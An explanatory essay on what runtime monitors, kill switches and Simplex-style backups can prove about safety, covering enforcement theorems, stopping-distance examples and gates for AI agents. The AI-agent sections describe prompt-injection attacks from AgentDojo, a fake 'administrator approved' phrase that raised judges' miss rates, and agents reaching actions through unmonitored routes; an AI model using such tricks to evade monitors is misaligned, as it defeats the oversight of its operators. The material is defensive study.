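# Can runtime monitors and kill switches establish that a system is safe?

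## What a runtime monitor does and what "establishing safety" would mean

A runtime monitor observes a running system and can trigger a protective response. It may block a single action, hand control to a backup, or stop the system altogether. Process plants and railways have relied on such devices for generations, and engineers now fit them to robots, image-recognition software for aircraft, and AI agents that act through software tools. The crudest protective response is a kill switch, which halts a system or cuts off its ability to act and can be triggered by a person or a monitor.

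Much of the appeal of runtime monitors and kill switches is that engineers can test them. Each is a measurable control, meaning a protective function whose performance can be expressed as a number, such as how many milliseconds it takes to stop the system or how many hazards it detects out of a hundred. The system being monitored can rarely be measured as cleanly, particularly if it is a trained neural network. People who build monitoring frameworks usually say that good figures for the monitor do not settle whether the whole system is safe, though it is natural to hope they would. Whether these builders are right depends on what the figures measure and which of several meanings of "safe" is intended.

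### The parts of a monitor

Every monitor senses something, applies a rule to decide whether the reading indicates a hazard, and acts on the result. The action must bring the system into a safe state, one it can enter and stay in without causing the harm in question. Each stage can fail even when the others work.

*OperAItor* (2026), a framework in which AI agents run a simulated chemical plant, has eleven automatic interlocks that guard the equipment. One of them stops the heating and turns on emergency cooling water when the reactor reaches 348 K (about 75 °C), and it resets only when the temperature has dropped below 345 K. The interlocks have their own measurements, so a faulty sensor in the ordinary control loop does not affect their readings, and the agents cannot move the thresholds or override the commands. *OperAItor* still treats the correct command and the physical response as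 two separate results. The interlock may call for cooling water at the right moment while a stuck valve delivers none, and a test of the trip logic alone would count that as a success.

The key measure for sensing is coverage, which is how many of the relevant hazards produce a signal the sensor can detect. A temperature probe, for example, has no coverage of a leaking flange. For the decision, testers count misses (hazards on which the monitor fails to act) and false trips (interventions when there was no hazard). For actuation, they measure latency and how often the stop physically succeeds. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety in robots that run on learned models, recommends all of these measures and says that detection and response together must take less time than the hazard needs to become unrecoverable. Whether a delay of 200 milliseconds is acceptable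 therefore depends on how fast the hazard develops. False trips can also use up some of that time. When a drone must find an emergency landing spot, a monitor that keeps rejecting good spots slows the selection, and *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing* (2022) counts slow selection as a possible hazard in itself.

Reducing a monitor's misses usually increases its false trips, and vice versa. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, measured both for a neural network that locates the runway in images from a landing aircraft. On 2,212 synthetic images, the network made an error 20.2% of the time, by outlining the runway too loosely, overlooking it, or finding one where there was none. They then placed three monitors in series. One compared the aircraft's position and attitude with the approach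 path the network was trained for, one rejected images whose brightness, saturation and similar properties lay at the edge of the training data, and one checked for unusual values inside the network.

Together, the three monitors caught errors on 9.7% of the images and missed errors on 10.5%. They also rejected a further 31.1% of the images, on which the network had been right. Dario and colleagues call these three shares safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost, terms from *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022). The monitors therefore missed about half of the network's errors and wrongly rejected nearly four in ten of its correct answers. Dario and colleagues consider the loss of availability too great for a safety-critical system. "Hazard" here means a wrong outline on one image, and the experiment did not address how many wrong outlines it takes to endanger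 an aircraft.

Whether a stop ends in a safe state depends on the machine. Halting suits a robot arm bolted to the floor. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that it can be dangerous for a robot that is balancing or carrying a person, and *Physical AI* (2026), another robotics survey, adds that cutting the power may release a load. When an AI agent runs in several places at once, stopping it at one point may leave its activity running elsewhere. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) treats this problem as central to halting such agents.

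### A person's hand or an automatic trip

When a person pulls a kill switch, the person senses the hazard and decides to act, and the device only carries out the stop. Perez starts from the red button beside an escalator, a very favourable case because the hazard is visible, recognising it takes no expertise, and pressing the button needs no permission. Even here, people may fail to press the button when they should, or someone may press it without cause and injure riders with the sudden halt. A bench test of the button would reveal neither problem. Perez therefore distinguishes the switch, which is a device, from stopping, which is a practice that also needs authority to act and evidence that action is due.

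Measuring how well the device works is still useful. *Athena* (Fabian, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes a remote emergency stop for a 50 kg tracked rescue robot and reports how quickly it triggers. That measurement doesn't show whether an operator with a poor view of the rubble would see the need to press it. If a robot of this kind instead cut its own power whenever it had received no message for 300 milliseconds, nobody would have to notice a problem. At 1.5 m/s, the top speed of the robot in the paper, it would still travel 45 cm in that time, and whether that matters depends on what is ahead of it.

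Operators also tend not to press an emergency stop because it can mean a costly interruption and a slow restart, according to *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026). The paper proposes a milder control that suspends the automation for a set time and then lets it resume. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* assigns collisions and losses of balance to automatic protection because humans respond too slowly, and leaves people the ambiguous cases that allow time to think. Even in those cases, a stop button gives little protection if the operator lacks the information, training, physical access or time to use it.

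An automatic trip removes human hesitation, but whether it fires when it should then depends entirely on the sensor and the threshold. It can also be affected by the same fault as the system it guards. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026), a paper on what tests in bounded environments can support, gives the example of a software stop command that waits in the same blocked message queue as everything else. The fault that makes the stop necessary also delays it, even though the stop may look independent on a system diagram.

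### Five claims that a good test result might support

Suppose that all the tests of a monitor come back favourable. At least five conclusions are on offer, in rising order of strength:

1. The control works when invoked. Someone presses the button, or the monitor issues its command, and the machine stops.
2. The control is invoked when needed, at a measured rate. The monitor catches, say, 95 of every 100 hazards of a given kind.
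3. A stated rule is never broken, under stated assumptions. Formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves things about systems, calls a rule of the form "this never happens" a safety property, and the name does not imply that the system is safe.
4. The risk is acceptable in a stated operating domain, meaning the range of environments and conditions for which someone makes the claim.
5. The system is safe in any environment.

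The speed test of the rescue robot's emergency stop is evidence about whether the control works when invoked, but not about anything higher on the list. Detection rates like those from the runway experiment are evidence about the next item up, but only for the mix of situations in the test set. When Dario and colleagues artificially degraded their images, the detection rate of the monitor that checks image properties varied widely with the type and severity of the degradation. Under the heaviest random noise, it caught every error because it rejected every image. Under a medium "frosted" blur, with the same thresholds, it caught roughly one error in six.

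A claim that a rule is never broken does not include a failure rate. It covers every case in which its assumptions hold, and no others. Unlike the lower claims, a claim of acceptable risk also depends on how severe the harm would be, who is exposed to it, and how much residual risk (the risk that remains after all protective measures) those people should have to bear. The list is ordered by ambition more than by strict logic, since a machine that breaks a rule may still pose an acceptable risk if the breaches are rare and mild.

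Careful authors do not claim that a system is safe in every environment, because that would include environments where the sensor detects nothing and the brakes have no grip. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* grades robots from T0, where nobody has substantiated any claim, to T5. Even T5 means only that the operator keeps a bounded claim valid while the robot, its software and its tasks change. The same robot can hold different grades for different jobs.

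### Proof, confidence and acceptable risk

The word "establish" covers three standards that people often confuse. One is proof, which shows that a conclusion follows from a model and a set of assumptions. A single counterexample that satisfies the assumptions is enough to refute a proof, and even a million successful runs don't strengthen it. Because a proof takes the model as given, it can't show whether the model fits the actual valve or floor.

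Statistical confidence concerns rates. Testers sample occasions, count the failures, and infer with some stated confidence that the true rate lies below a bound. For a protective function, the usual measure is the probability of failure on demand, the chance that the function fails on a randomly chosen occasion when it is needed. Software has such a probability because the circumstances that activate a bug arise at random, even though, as Rushby grants in *Reliability of Monitored Systems*, the bug is certain to cause a failure whenever they recur. The figure therefore describes the software and its surroundings together, and it may no longer apply if an operator moves the unchanged software to another site.

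Reich (2020) describes the task as creating justified belief that a system poses no unacceptable risk to its environment. Both "justified" and "unacceptable" need an argument. Tests can help estimate how often harm occurs and how bad it is, but they can't determine how much risk is acceptable. That is a judgement somebody has to make and defend. For example, a delivery robot that nudges a stack of boxes once a month is a nuisance, but a robot that nudges a patient on crutches that often probably should not be allowed in the building.

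A system can meet either of these standards without meeting the other. An engineer might prove that a robot never exceeds a certain force, when that limit is too high for a child. A factory might reasonably accept a slow, fenced-off machine even though nobody has proved anything about it. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* also describes what limits each kind of evidence: formal results depend on the fidelity of the model, statistical results on the sampling, controlled tests on the scenarios they cover, and field records on the amount of exposure and the honesty of the reporting. It advises against combining them into one score, which seems right, since strong evidence of one kind doesn't fill a gap in another.

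### A truck on a wet floor

An automated warehouse truck illustrates the difference between the claims. The truck travels at 2 m/s, its monitor needs 0.3 s to react to an obstacle, and its brakes slow it at 2 m/s². It covers 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 m before braking and another v²/2a = 4/4 = 1.0 m while braking, so it stops in 1.6 m. Its designers set the monitor to trip when an obstacle is 2.0 m away, which leaves 0.4 m to spare, and the truck passes every test on a dry floor.

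Then someone mops the floor, and the wet surface halves the truck's braking to 1 m/s². The braking distance doubles to 2.0 m, which raises the total stopping distance to 2.6 m. The truck hits the obstacle at about 1.1 m/s, even though the stop control worked exactly as measured. The sensor detected the obstacle at 2.0 m, the command went out within 0.3 s, and the brakes came on in full. Even with an instantaneous reaction, the truck would have needed the whole 2.0 m to stop, so a faster monitor could not have given it any margin.

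This truck's control still works when invoked, and the monitor still invokes it when needed. The rule "the truck never touches a stationary obstacle" also still holds at this speed, reaction time and trip distance, provided the brakes achieve at least 1.43 m/s². On the wet floor the brakes fell short of that, but the reasoning behind the rule remains valid. Even on a dry floor, the obstacle may not be stationary. A person walking towards the truck at 1 m/s covers 1.3 m in the time the truck takes to stop, so the two need 2.9 m between them and have only 2.0 m. Whether the risk is acceptable depends on how often the floor is wet, who works in the aisles and what an impact at 1.1 m/s does to them, none of which was recorded in the stopping tests.

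Once somebody knows about the water, the problem is easy to fix with a trip distance of 3 m or a speed limit of 1.7 m/s on wet days. Another ten thousand stops on the dry floor would not have shown that either was needed. Singh and colleagues turn this into a rule for reading test results: a claim about deployment is only as strong as the weakest piece of evidence it needs, and more evidence of a kind that is already strong does not strengthen it. They add that even a strong rating under the rule is not a probability of safety. For the truck, the weakest piece is the floor's grip, which was assumed in the dry tests. Almost every measured control depends on a similar assumption, so any body of evidence about monitors and kill switches has to be examined for what justifies moving a claim from one level to the next.

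## Theorems on what a monitor can enforce

An engineer needs a proof to claim that a monitored system never breaks a stated rule. No such proof is possible for some rules, because no monitor could enforce them, however fast or accurate its parts. By 2000, computer scientists had worked out which rules simple monitors can enforce, and recent work has done the same for monitors of AI agents that send emails and move money.

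### Traces, safety and liveness

The theorems describe a system's behaviour as a trace, the sequence of actions the system takes. "Log in, pay, confirm, log out" is a short trace of a payment system. Traces can be infinite, since many servers and controllers have no planned end. A property is a rule that accepts or rejects each trace without comparing it to other traces.

A safety property requires that something never happens. Every trace that breaks it does so after finitely many steps, and no later step can undo the violation. For example, once an assistant has emailed a customer list to a stranger, no further action makes the trace acceptable. A liveness property requires that something eventually happens, such as every payment getting a confirmation. Any finite trace can be continued in a way that satisfies the property, so no finite observation can refute it. Alpern and Schneider (1985)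 proved in *Defining liveness* that every property is a combination of one safety property and one liveness property. A rule for a lift, for instance, might require that it never moves with its doors open (safety) and that it eventually reaches every floor where someone has called it (liveness).

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* gives information flow as an example of a requirement that is not a property in this sense. A program leaks a secret if its output would have differed had the secret been different, and a single trace can't show that. A monitor that observes one run at a time can at best enforce a stricter rule that prevents leaks, such as a ban on sending any message after reading a file.

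### A monitor that can only halt

The simplest monitor checks each step that a system is about to take and terminates the system if the step would break the rule. Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties. The monitor can base its decision only on the trace so far. If that trace is unacceptable, the monitor can't let the system continue, even if later steps could correct the problem, because the system might stop before taking them. It must therefore reject every continuation of an unacceptable trace, and it must do so after finitely many steps, because otherwise it would never terminate the system. Together these conditions define a safety property.

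The payment rule fails them. The infinite trace "pay, wait, wait, wait, …" breaks the rule, but a confirmation could still arrive after any finite number of waits, so the monitor can't detect a violation at any step. Halting the system during the wait only ensures that the confirmation never comes. Blocking the payment at the outset would prevent the violation, but it would also block the acceptable trace "pay, confirm".

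A monitor may only be able to enforce a much weaker rule than the one people want. In one of Schneider's examples, a monitor ensures that a seller who has taken a customer's money does nothing else before delivering the service. The monitor can't ensure delivery, because the seller may stop acting altogether, which the rule allows.

A deadline turns the payment rule into a safety property, because "no payment waits more than 60 seconds for its confirmation" fails at a definite moment. A halting monitor still can't enforce it, because time keeps passing after the program stops. Schneider makes this point about waiting times for a shared resource, and notes that such a rule becomes enforceable if it counts the program's own steps instead of seconds. Rules for physical machines, however, have to count real time. For example, "the reactor never spends more than ten seconds above 350 K" is a safety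 property, but a monitor can't enforce it by halting the control software, because that doesn't cool the reactor.

### Holding actions back and releasing them

A system that does nothing satisfies almost any safety property, so enforcing the property isn't enough to make a monitor useful. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker require a monitor to be sound, meaning that everything it lets through obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that it doesn't change behaviour that already obeys the rule. They study the edit automaton, a more capable monitor that can suppress a system's actions and insert actions of its own.

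An edit automaton can enforce the payment rule. When the system tries to pay, the monitor holds the payment and lets the system carry on as though it had gone through. If the confirmation arrives, the monitor releases both actions in order. If it never arrives, the monitor never releases the payment, so no payment is left unconfirmed.

The method works for what Ligatti and colleagues call infinite renewal properties. An infinite trace satisfies such a property if and only if there are infinitely many points at which the trace so far is acceptable. At each of these points, the monitor can release what it has been holding. These properties include every safety property and some liveness properties.

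A monitor that must preserve the order of events can't enforce every policy one might want. Suppose each payment needs its own confirmation, and the next payment always goes out before the last confirmation comes in: pay 1, pay 2, confirm 1, pay 3, confirm 2, and so on. Every payment is eventually confirmed, but from the first payment onwards at least one is always outstanding, so the monitor would never reach a point where it could release anything. Ligatti and colleagues make the equivalent argument about resources that a program opens and closes.

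Holding back an action also works only if the action can wait. A monitor can't hold back an email until it sees the reply, because there will be no reply until the email is sent. For the same reason, the payment example works if "confirm" means a manager's approval, but not if it means the bank's receipt. Actions whose effect depends on timing are also unsuitable, since a brake command issued two seconds late is in effect a different command.

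Engineers don't have to write such monitors by hand. *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* (Aceto, Cassar and colleagues, 2018) gives a procedure that builds a monitor from a rule written in the safety part of a formal logic, and proves that the resulting monitor is correct. In one example, a server should answer each request before accepting another, and the monitor suppresses any request that comes too early.

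### An email and payments assistant

Many actions that AI agents take through software tools can't be undone. In a July preprint, *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) analyses a gate that inspects each action just before the agent takes it. The gate can allow the action, block it or substitute another. It can't hold a payment until a confirmation arrives, as an edit automaton could, so it can enforce only safety properties.

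The preprint's running example is an assistant that sends emails and transfers money for a user. Its transfers to any one recipient must stay within a daily cap. It must send nothing after the user revokes its access, and it must never email personal data to anyone outside an approved list.

A gate can check the cap exactly by keeping a running total for each recipient and day. With a cap of £500, it allows a transfer of £300 and then one of £150. It blocks a further £100, which would bring the total to £550, and leaves the total at £450. Revocation needs only a flag that the gate sets once and reads before every message. Both checks are exact, so there is no detection rate to measure.

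Ray proves a general result for rules of this sort, assuming that every fact the rule depends on is available without error. A gate can be both sound and transparent for exactly those safety properties whose acceptable histories it can recognise with the memory it has. One half of the proof constructs the gate by running a recogniser alongside the agent and blocking any action that would lead to a forbidden state. The other half generalises the trace "pay, wait, wait, …". If a rule is not a safety property, there is a forbidden endless trace that looks, at every step, like the beginning of an acceptable one. A transparent gate must allow each step, so it allows the whole forbidden trace.

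Even exact rules can be hard to check for mistakes. If a rule language has two counters that can go down as well as up, its rules can simulate any computer program. No general method can then determine whether a given set of rules could ever block anything, because that is as hard as determining whether an arbitrary program halts. This matters in practice because a set of rules that blocks nothing would pass any test for false trips. Ray shows that a more restricted language, with counters that only go up, avoids this problem and can still express spending caps, rate limits and revocation.

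### When the rule needs a judge

No counter can determine whether an email contains personal data, because that depends on what the email means. The gate needs a judge, typically another language model, to score each email for risk, and the gate blocks any email whose score reaches a threshold. The threshold sets the balance between misses and false blocks, which are this gate's false trips.

The best achievable balance between missed violations and false blocks depends on the information available. For any given miss rate, the Neyman–Pearson lemma identifies the rule with the lowest achievable rate of false blocks. This rule blocks the actions whose evidence is most likely under a violation relative to a harmless action. A committee of judges with the same information cannot do better. Better information can improve the frontier, which is the curve of best achievable combinations of the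 two error rates, but a particular judge may fail to use that information.

An experiment by Ray illustrates both points. It used 123 pairs of tool calls in which the call and the instruction behind it were identical. In one member of each pair, the instruction came from the user, who had authority to give it, and in the other it came from untrusted text returned by a tool. A judge that receives only the call cannot tell the two apart. When three judges also received the same context, the one with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised call the higher score in about 97% of pairs, counting ties as half. The judge with 3 billion did so in 56%, and the one with half a billion did no better than chance.

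Small miss rates also add up over a session. If a judge misses 5% of violations, misses are independent, and an agent attempts twenty violations, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

### A guarantee from past violations

A technique called conformal calibration can turn a judge's scores on past violations into a bound on its future misses. Suppose an operator has 39 past violations and will tolerate a miss rate of 10%. The operator sorts their scores from lowest to highest and sets the threshold at the fourth lowest, and the gate blocks anything that scores at or above it. If the next violation is of the same kind as the earlier ones, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 40 among the combined scores. The gate misses the violation only if its score is among the lowest four, which has a probability of 4 in 40, or 10%.

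The guarantee is an average over the past violations an operator might have collected as well as over future ones, so an unlucky collection can produce a gate that misses more than 10% of future violations. It limits only misses, so a gate that blocks every action satisfies it, and the procedure blocks everything when it has too few past violations. To avoid this, a 5% limit requires at least 19 past violations. If the operator wants at most a 10% chance of any miss in a session of twenty actions and divides that allowance equally among them, each action gets 0.5% and the requirement rises to 199. Calibrating on whole sessions avoids the division, but then each future session as a whole must resemble past sessions.

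Ray tried the procedure on 132 instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents everyday tasks along with malicious instructions planted in their data. Only 35 of the instructions were violations, and half of those had to be kept for testing. With a 5% limit, the calibrated gates for all 23 judges blocked everything. With a 10% limit, a gate using the open model Gemma-2-9B missed about 1% of violations. Allowing for sampling error, it also blocked between 66% and 90% of the permitted instructions, which an operator who saw only the miss rate would not have known.

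Attackers can also make sure that future violations don't resemble past ones. Ray added a short phrase to each of the 35 violations, claiming that an administrator had already approved it, and kept the threshold at the middle of the scale. Miss rates rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of the eleven judges, including from 23% to 80% for Gemma-2-9B. The changes for the other three were within sampling error. An operator could restore the guarantee by calibrating to a stricter limit, but would first need a proven ceiling on how much any permitted rewording can raise the miss rate. Finding such a ceiling is an open problem. The spending cap doesn't have this weakness, because the running total doesn't depend on how anyone words the request.

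### How blocking changes what comes next

Miss and false-block rates from a fixed set of examples don't account for what an agent does after a block. It may give up, try again or find another way to the same end. Ray uses two imaginary systems to show why logs recorded without a gate can't settle this. In both, the first proposed action is a violation half the time, and the judge gives every action the same score. If nothing blocks that action, the next is always harmless, so the two systems produce indistinguishable logs. After a block, the first system proposes a harmless action, while the second proposes one that is a violation half the time. To let no violation through, a gate must block one action in the first system and two in the second. On average, it blocks half a harmless action in the first and one in the second, and the logs can't show which loss to expect.

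Ray then ran an agent with the gate in place. The agent, built on the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, worked through AgentDojo's banking, Slack, travel and workspace tasks while exposed to planted instructions meant to hijack it. Ray ran 949 episodes for each arrangement.

| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 | 25.4% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |
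| 3-billion-parameter judge | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |

The smaller judge's gate reduced successful attacks by far more than chance would explain, but it did so by blocking 78% of the calls the agent tried to make. If each attack had depended on a single call and the agent had never retried, a gate that blocked calls at random, at the same rate in each group of tasks, would have left about 14 successful attacks. The judge's gate left fewer, but much of the reduction could have come simply from blocking so many calls. In the workspace tasks, no attack succeeded even without a gate, yet the gate blocked 85% of calls and the share of tasks completed fell from 26.4% to 16.3%.

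The larger judge, Gemma-2-9B, had separated violations from permitted instructions fairly well on the fixed examples, but it made no significant difference at any of the three thresholds Ray tried. On the banking tasks it blocked up to 35% of calls, and successful attacks fell only from 12 to 9.

A second run tested each of the 389 banking, Slack and travel episodes with and without a gate. With the smaller judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 succeeded only with it. With the larger judge, the figures were 29 and 22. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate as proof that blocking leads the agent into new behaviour. Some may be noise, since the same ungated episodes produced 45 successful attacks in the first run and 38 in the second. The agent was also weak, and a stronger one would complete more tasks and might be easier to hijack.

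### What the proofs take for granted

To rely on an enforcement theorem in practice, an engineer has to check at least three conditions.

The rule a monitor enforces has to exclude the harm it is meant to prevent. An assistant that pays £500 to each of ten accounts respects a cap of £500 per recipient, even if all ten belong to the same fraudster. Translating an ordinary requirement into a formal one is also harder than it looks. A ban on sending messages after reading a file works only if the definition of "send" includes every way of sending, and Schneider warns that some of these may be "buried deep within the bowels of the target". An office assistant, for example, could send a message as a note attached to a calendar invitation.

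The monitor needs accurate information. The daily cap, for example, relies on a trusted clock to date each transfer. If the agent could supply the dates, it could assign every transfer to a new day, and the daily total would restart from zero each time.

A third condition is complete mediation: every action with an effect must pass through the monitor. A gate on the assistant's transfer tool does not stop a payment made through the bank's website in a browser, and only experiments can show how often agents find such routes. Schneider also requires that the system be unable to tamper with the monitor's memory or rules. The monitor must also be free of mistakes. In the framework of Aceto and colleagues, a monitor that encounters an action its instructions do not cover permanently stops intervening, so a gap in a hand-written monitor can leave the system running with no protection.

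Schneider saw no obstacle to using these monitors in safety-critical systems, because most of what those systems require has the form "this never happens". But many of those systems can't safely just stop. Ray's theorem assumes that a blocked action has no effect on the outside world, which is reasonable for an unsent email. An aircraft on its final approach keeps moving even when a monitor blocks a command, so its monitor needs a trusted backup that can take over the flying.

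## Proofs for systems that switch to a trusted backup

In runtime assurance, a monitor watches an unverified controller and switches to a trusted backup while the backup can still keep the system safe. The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues described in 1998. Crenshaw (2008), a doctoral student of Sha's, describes the aim as keeping the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another. The architecture has a proof that covers the whole system, even when the normal controller is something nobody could verify, such as a neural network or a person.

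### Using a component that nobody has verified

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, introduces the idea with a sorting example. Suppose programmers have verified a slow sorting program but not a fast one. They can still use the fast one if a small verified component lets it rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any. When the fast program finishes, the component checks that the list is in order, which takes a single pass. If the list is out of order, or the fast program overruns its time limit, the slow program sorts it, so the output is correct whatever the fast program does.

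A steering command is harder to check than a sorted list, because there is often no way to tell whether it is the right one. Sha's solution is to allow any command, even a poor one, that would leave the machine in a state the backup can recover from. Sha's example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight-control software is complex and was new with the aircraft, while its secondary controller uses simpler control laws that had been used on the Boeing 747 for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

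A Simplex system repeats the same cycle at every control step, perhaps ten times a second:

1. The unverified controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor uses a model of the machine to predict the state that the command would lead to.
3. If the backup could recover from that state, the command goes through.
4. Otherwise, the backup's command replaces it.

Some designs hand control back as soon as a proposal passes the check again. Others keep the backup in control until the machine reaches a particular state or a person resets the system.

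### Why the switch has to come early

A machine can satisfy a safety rule now and already be certain to break it. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, but no brakes could stop it in time. The paper therefore distinguishes the states that satisfy the rule now from a smaller set, usually called recoverable states, in which the controls can keep the machine from breaking it. The monitor has to keep the machine inside the smaller set.

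A car that can brake at 5 m/s² needs v²/10 metres to stop from speed v, so at distance d from a wall it is recoverable if 10d − v² is zero or more. At 15 m/s (54 km/h), it needs 22.5 m. Suppose it is 25 m from the wall and its controller proposes accelerating at 5 m/s² for the next tenth of a second. The car would then be 23.5 m away at 15.5 m/s and would need 24.0 m to stop. The monitor rejects the proposal and brakes, and the car stops 2.5 m from the wall. From 30 m away, the monitor would have accepted the same proposal.

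### The invariance argument

The proof that this works for all time needs little notation. Let x be the state of the machine, such as the car's distance and speed. Let F(x, u) be the state one step after the machine receives command u in state x, and let b(x) be the command that the backup gives in state x. The designers have to find a set S of states with two properties:

- every state in S obeys the rule;
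- if x is in S, then F(x, b(x)) is also in S.

The second property is invariance, which means that the machine never leaves S while the backup controls it. The monitor lets a proposed command u through if F(x, u) is in S, and otherwise applies b(x).

Suppose the machine is in S. If the monitor lets the command through, the next state is in S because the monitor has checked that it will be. If the monitor uses the backup's command, the next state is in S by invariance. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so a machine that starts in S never leaves it and never breaks the rule. The argument doesn't depend on how the unverified controller chooses its commands, so the proof also covers a controller that always proposes the worst possible command.

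For the car, S contains the states in which 10d − v² is at least 0. Braking at 5 m/s² over a distance s reduces both 10d and v² by 10s, so the difference stays the same until the car stops. This confirms the invariance property. For most machines, finding a suitable S takes far more work than the rest of the proof, and a carelessly chosen S may be so small that the backup controls the machine nearly all the time.

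### Control barrier functions and shields

Switching between full acceleration and full braking is unpleasant for passengers and can wear out the actuators. Control barrier functions apply the same idea more smoothly. The designer chooses a function h that is positive inside S and zero at its edge, such as h = 10d − v² for the car. A theorem that Nagumo published in 1942 implies that the machine stays in S if h is never falling when it reaches zero. In practice, a controller that reacted only at the edge would react too late, so the barrier method limits how fast h may fall everywhere in S:

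dh/dt ≥ −αh, where α is a positive constant.

The limit tightens as h approaches zero. At each step, a small optimisation finds the command within the limit that is closest to the proposed one. Let u be the car's acceleration towards the wall. Then dh/dt = −2v(5 + u), and with α equal to 1 per second the limit becomes u ≤ h/(2v) − 5. At 15 m/s, the car may accelerate at up to 0.8 m/s² when it is 40 m from the wall. At 30 m it must brake at 2.5 m/s² or harder, and at 22.5 m it must brake as hard as it can.

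Hobbs and colleagues emphasise that some command within the machine's physical limits must always satisfy the inequality. The car meets this requirement because full braking holds h constant. If a designer chose h without considering the strength of the brakes, the car could reach a state in which the optimisation has no solution.

Shields apply the idea to systems that a designer can describe with a finite list of states and actions. They are common in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. For example, a robot might use one unit of charge for every step or pause and have to avoid going flat away from its charger. It can get home whenever it has at least as many units of charge as steps back to the charger, so those states make up S. If the robot is five steps out with six units left, the shield allows a step towards the charger or a pause, but blocks a step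 away, which would leave the robot six steps out with five units. Hobbs and colleagues point out that merely penalising the robot during training for going flat wouldn't guarantee its safety in operation.

### When nobody can write down the recoverable set

Methods for computing S scale poorly to complex machines, and they often return a set much smaller than the true one. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that conditions designers work out in advance take little computation to check, but their guarantees depend on the accuracy of the underlying certificate. A restrictive certificate also makes the monitor intervene more than it needs to.

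The monitor can instead simulate the backup from the predicted state. If the simulated path obeys the rule and ends in a state already known to be safe, such as a standstill, the monitor accepts the proposal. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on F-16 fighters works roughly this way. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled its wings level and pulled up at 5 g, and it takes over when that path comes within a buffer distance of the terrain.

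Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, prove that such checks can keep a system safe even if its backup is unverified. Whenever the backup fails to produce a new safe path, the machine follows the last path that passed the checks. Their case studies include neural networks that keep groups of F-16s from colliding, although the networks sometimes issue unsafe commands.

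Simulation checks only a finite number of points along a path, so it could miss a brief violation between two of them, and long predictions are more sensitive to measurement errors. Larger buffers help, but they make the monitor intervene sooner. In 1995, engineers working on the F-16 system asked pilots to dive at the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. From the results, the engineers decided that a recovery would not count as a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

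### The premises of the proof

The invariance proof holds for a real machine only if all of the following are true.

| Premise | What the proof needs | A change that would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The machine starts in a recoverable state | An operator switches it on too close to a hazard |
| Dynamics model | The model predicts the machine's motion, or sets limits that the motion respects | Ice, strong wind, a heavier load |
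| Sensing | The monitor receives the true state, or a range that contains it | Fog, glare, a jammed satellite signal |
| Timing | The check and the switch finish within the control step | A crowded scene that takes longer to process |
| Actuator authority | The backup can brake, steer or climb as hard as the proof assumes | Worn brakes, thin air |
| Safe state | The backup can reach a safe state and stay there | A blocked landing site |
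| No bypass | Every command passes through the switch (complete mediation) | A software update that adds another route |
| Correct backup and switch | Neither contains a fault that could defeat the protection | A programming error |

A change of environment can break any of the first six. The last two depend on the people who build and maintain the machine, although unfamiliar conditions may expose an existing programming error.

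Rain lengthens the car's stopping distance, as the wet floor did for the warehouse truck. The designers can allow for this by proving invariance for every braking strength down to, say, 3 m/s². At 15 m/s, the car then has to begin braking at 37.5 m instead of 22.5 m, even on a dry road, and the proof still doesn't cover ice that allows only 1 m/s².

Damage to the machine can have the same effect as weather. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) uses the example of a cart that balances a pendulum. A damaged wheel increases the friction, so the recoverable set that designers computed for the undamaged cart may no longer be valid. *RSimplex* adds a second monitor that estimates how far the cart's motion departs from the model and switches to a more robust backup when the departure grows too large. Its proof covers more situations than the original, but it requires known limits on the departure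 and a minimum time between failures. It also assumes that the sensors and actuators never fail.

Timing errors can be just as serious. Suppose the car is 25.6 m from the wall and travelling at 15 m/s. The monitor correctly allows another tenth of a second of full acceleration, after which the car could still stop with about 5 cm to spare. If the monitor then stalls for a tenth of a second while the car keeps accelerating, the car will hit the wall at 5.6 m/s even under full braking. Designers often shrink the recoverable set by a margin to allow for the time between checks. They calculate this margin from the length of a step and the fastest rate at which the state can change, as *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) explains. The margin doesn't cover a stall that makes a step longer than planned.

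Sensing is particularly difficult when the monitor relies on machine learning to interpret camera images. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends the architecture to perception. It favours combining different algorithms or types of sensor, because running several copies of the same program doesn't help much if they all make the same mistake. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, an October 2026 research agenda by Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, proposes a Simplex layer for vehicles and robots that use large AI models. The models would turn camera images into an explicit description of objects and their positions, which a monitor could check against rules. Zheng and colleagues warn that errors in perception carry over into that description. A monitor could then apply its rules correctly to a description that puts a pedestrian in the wrong place.

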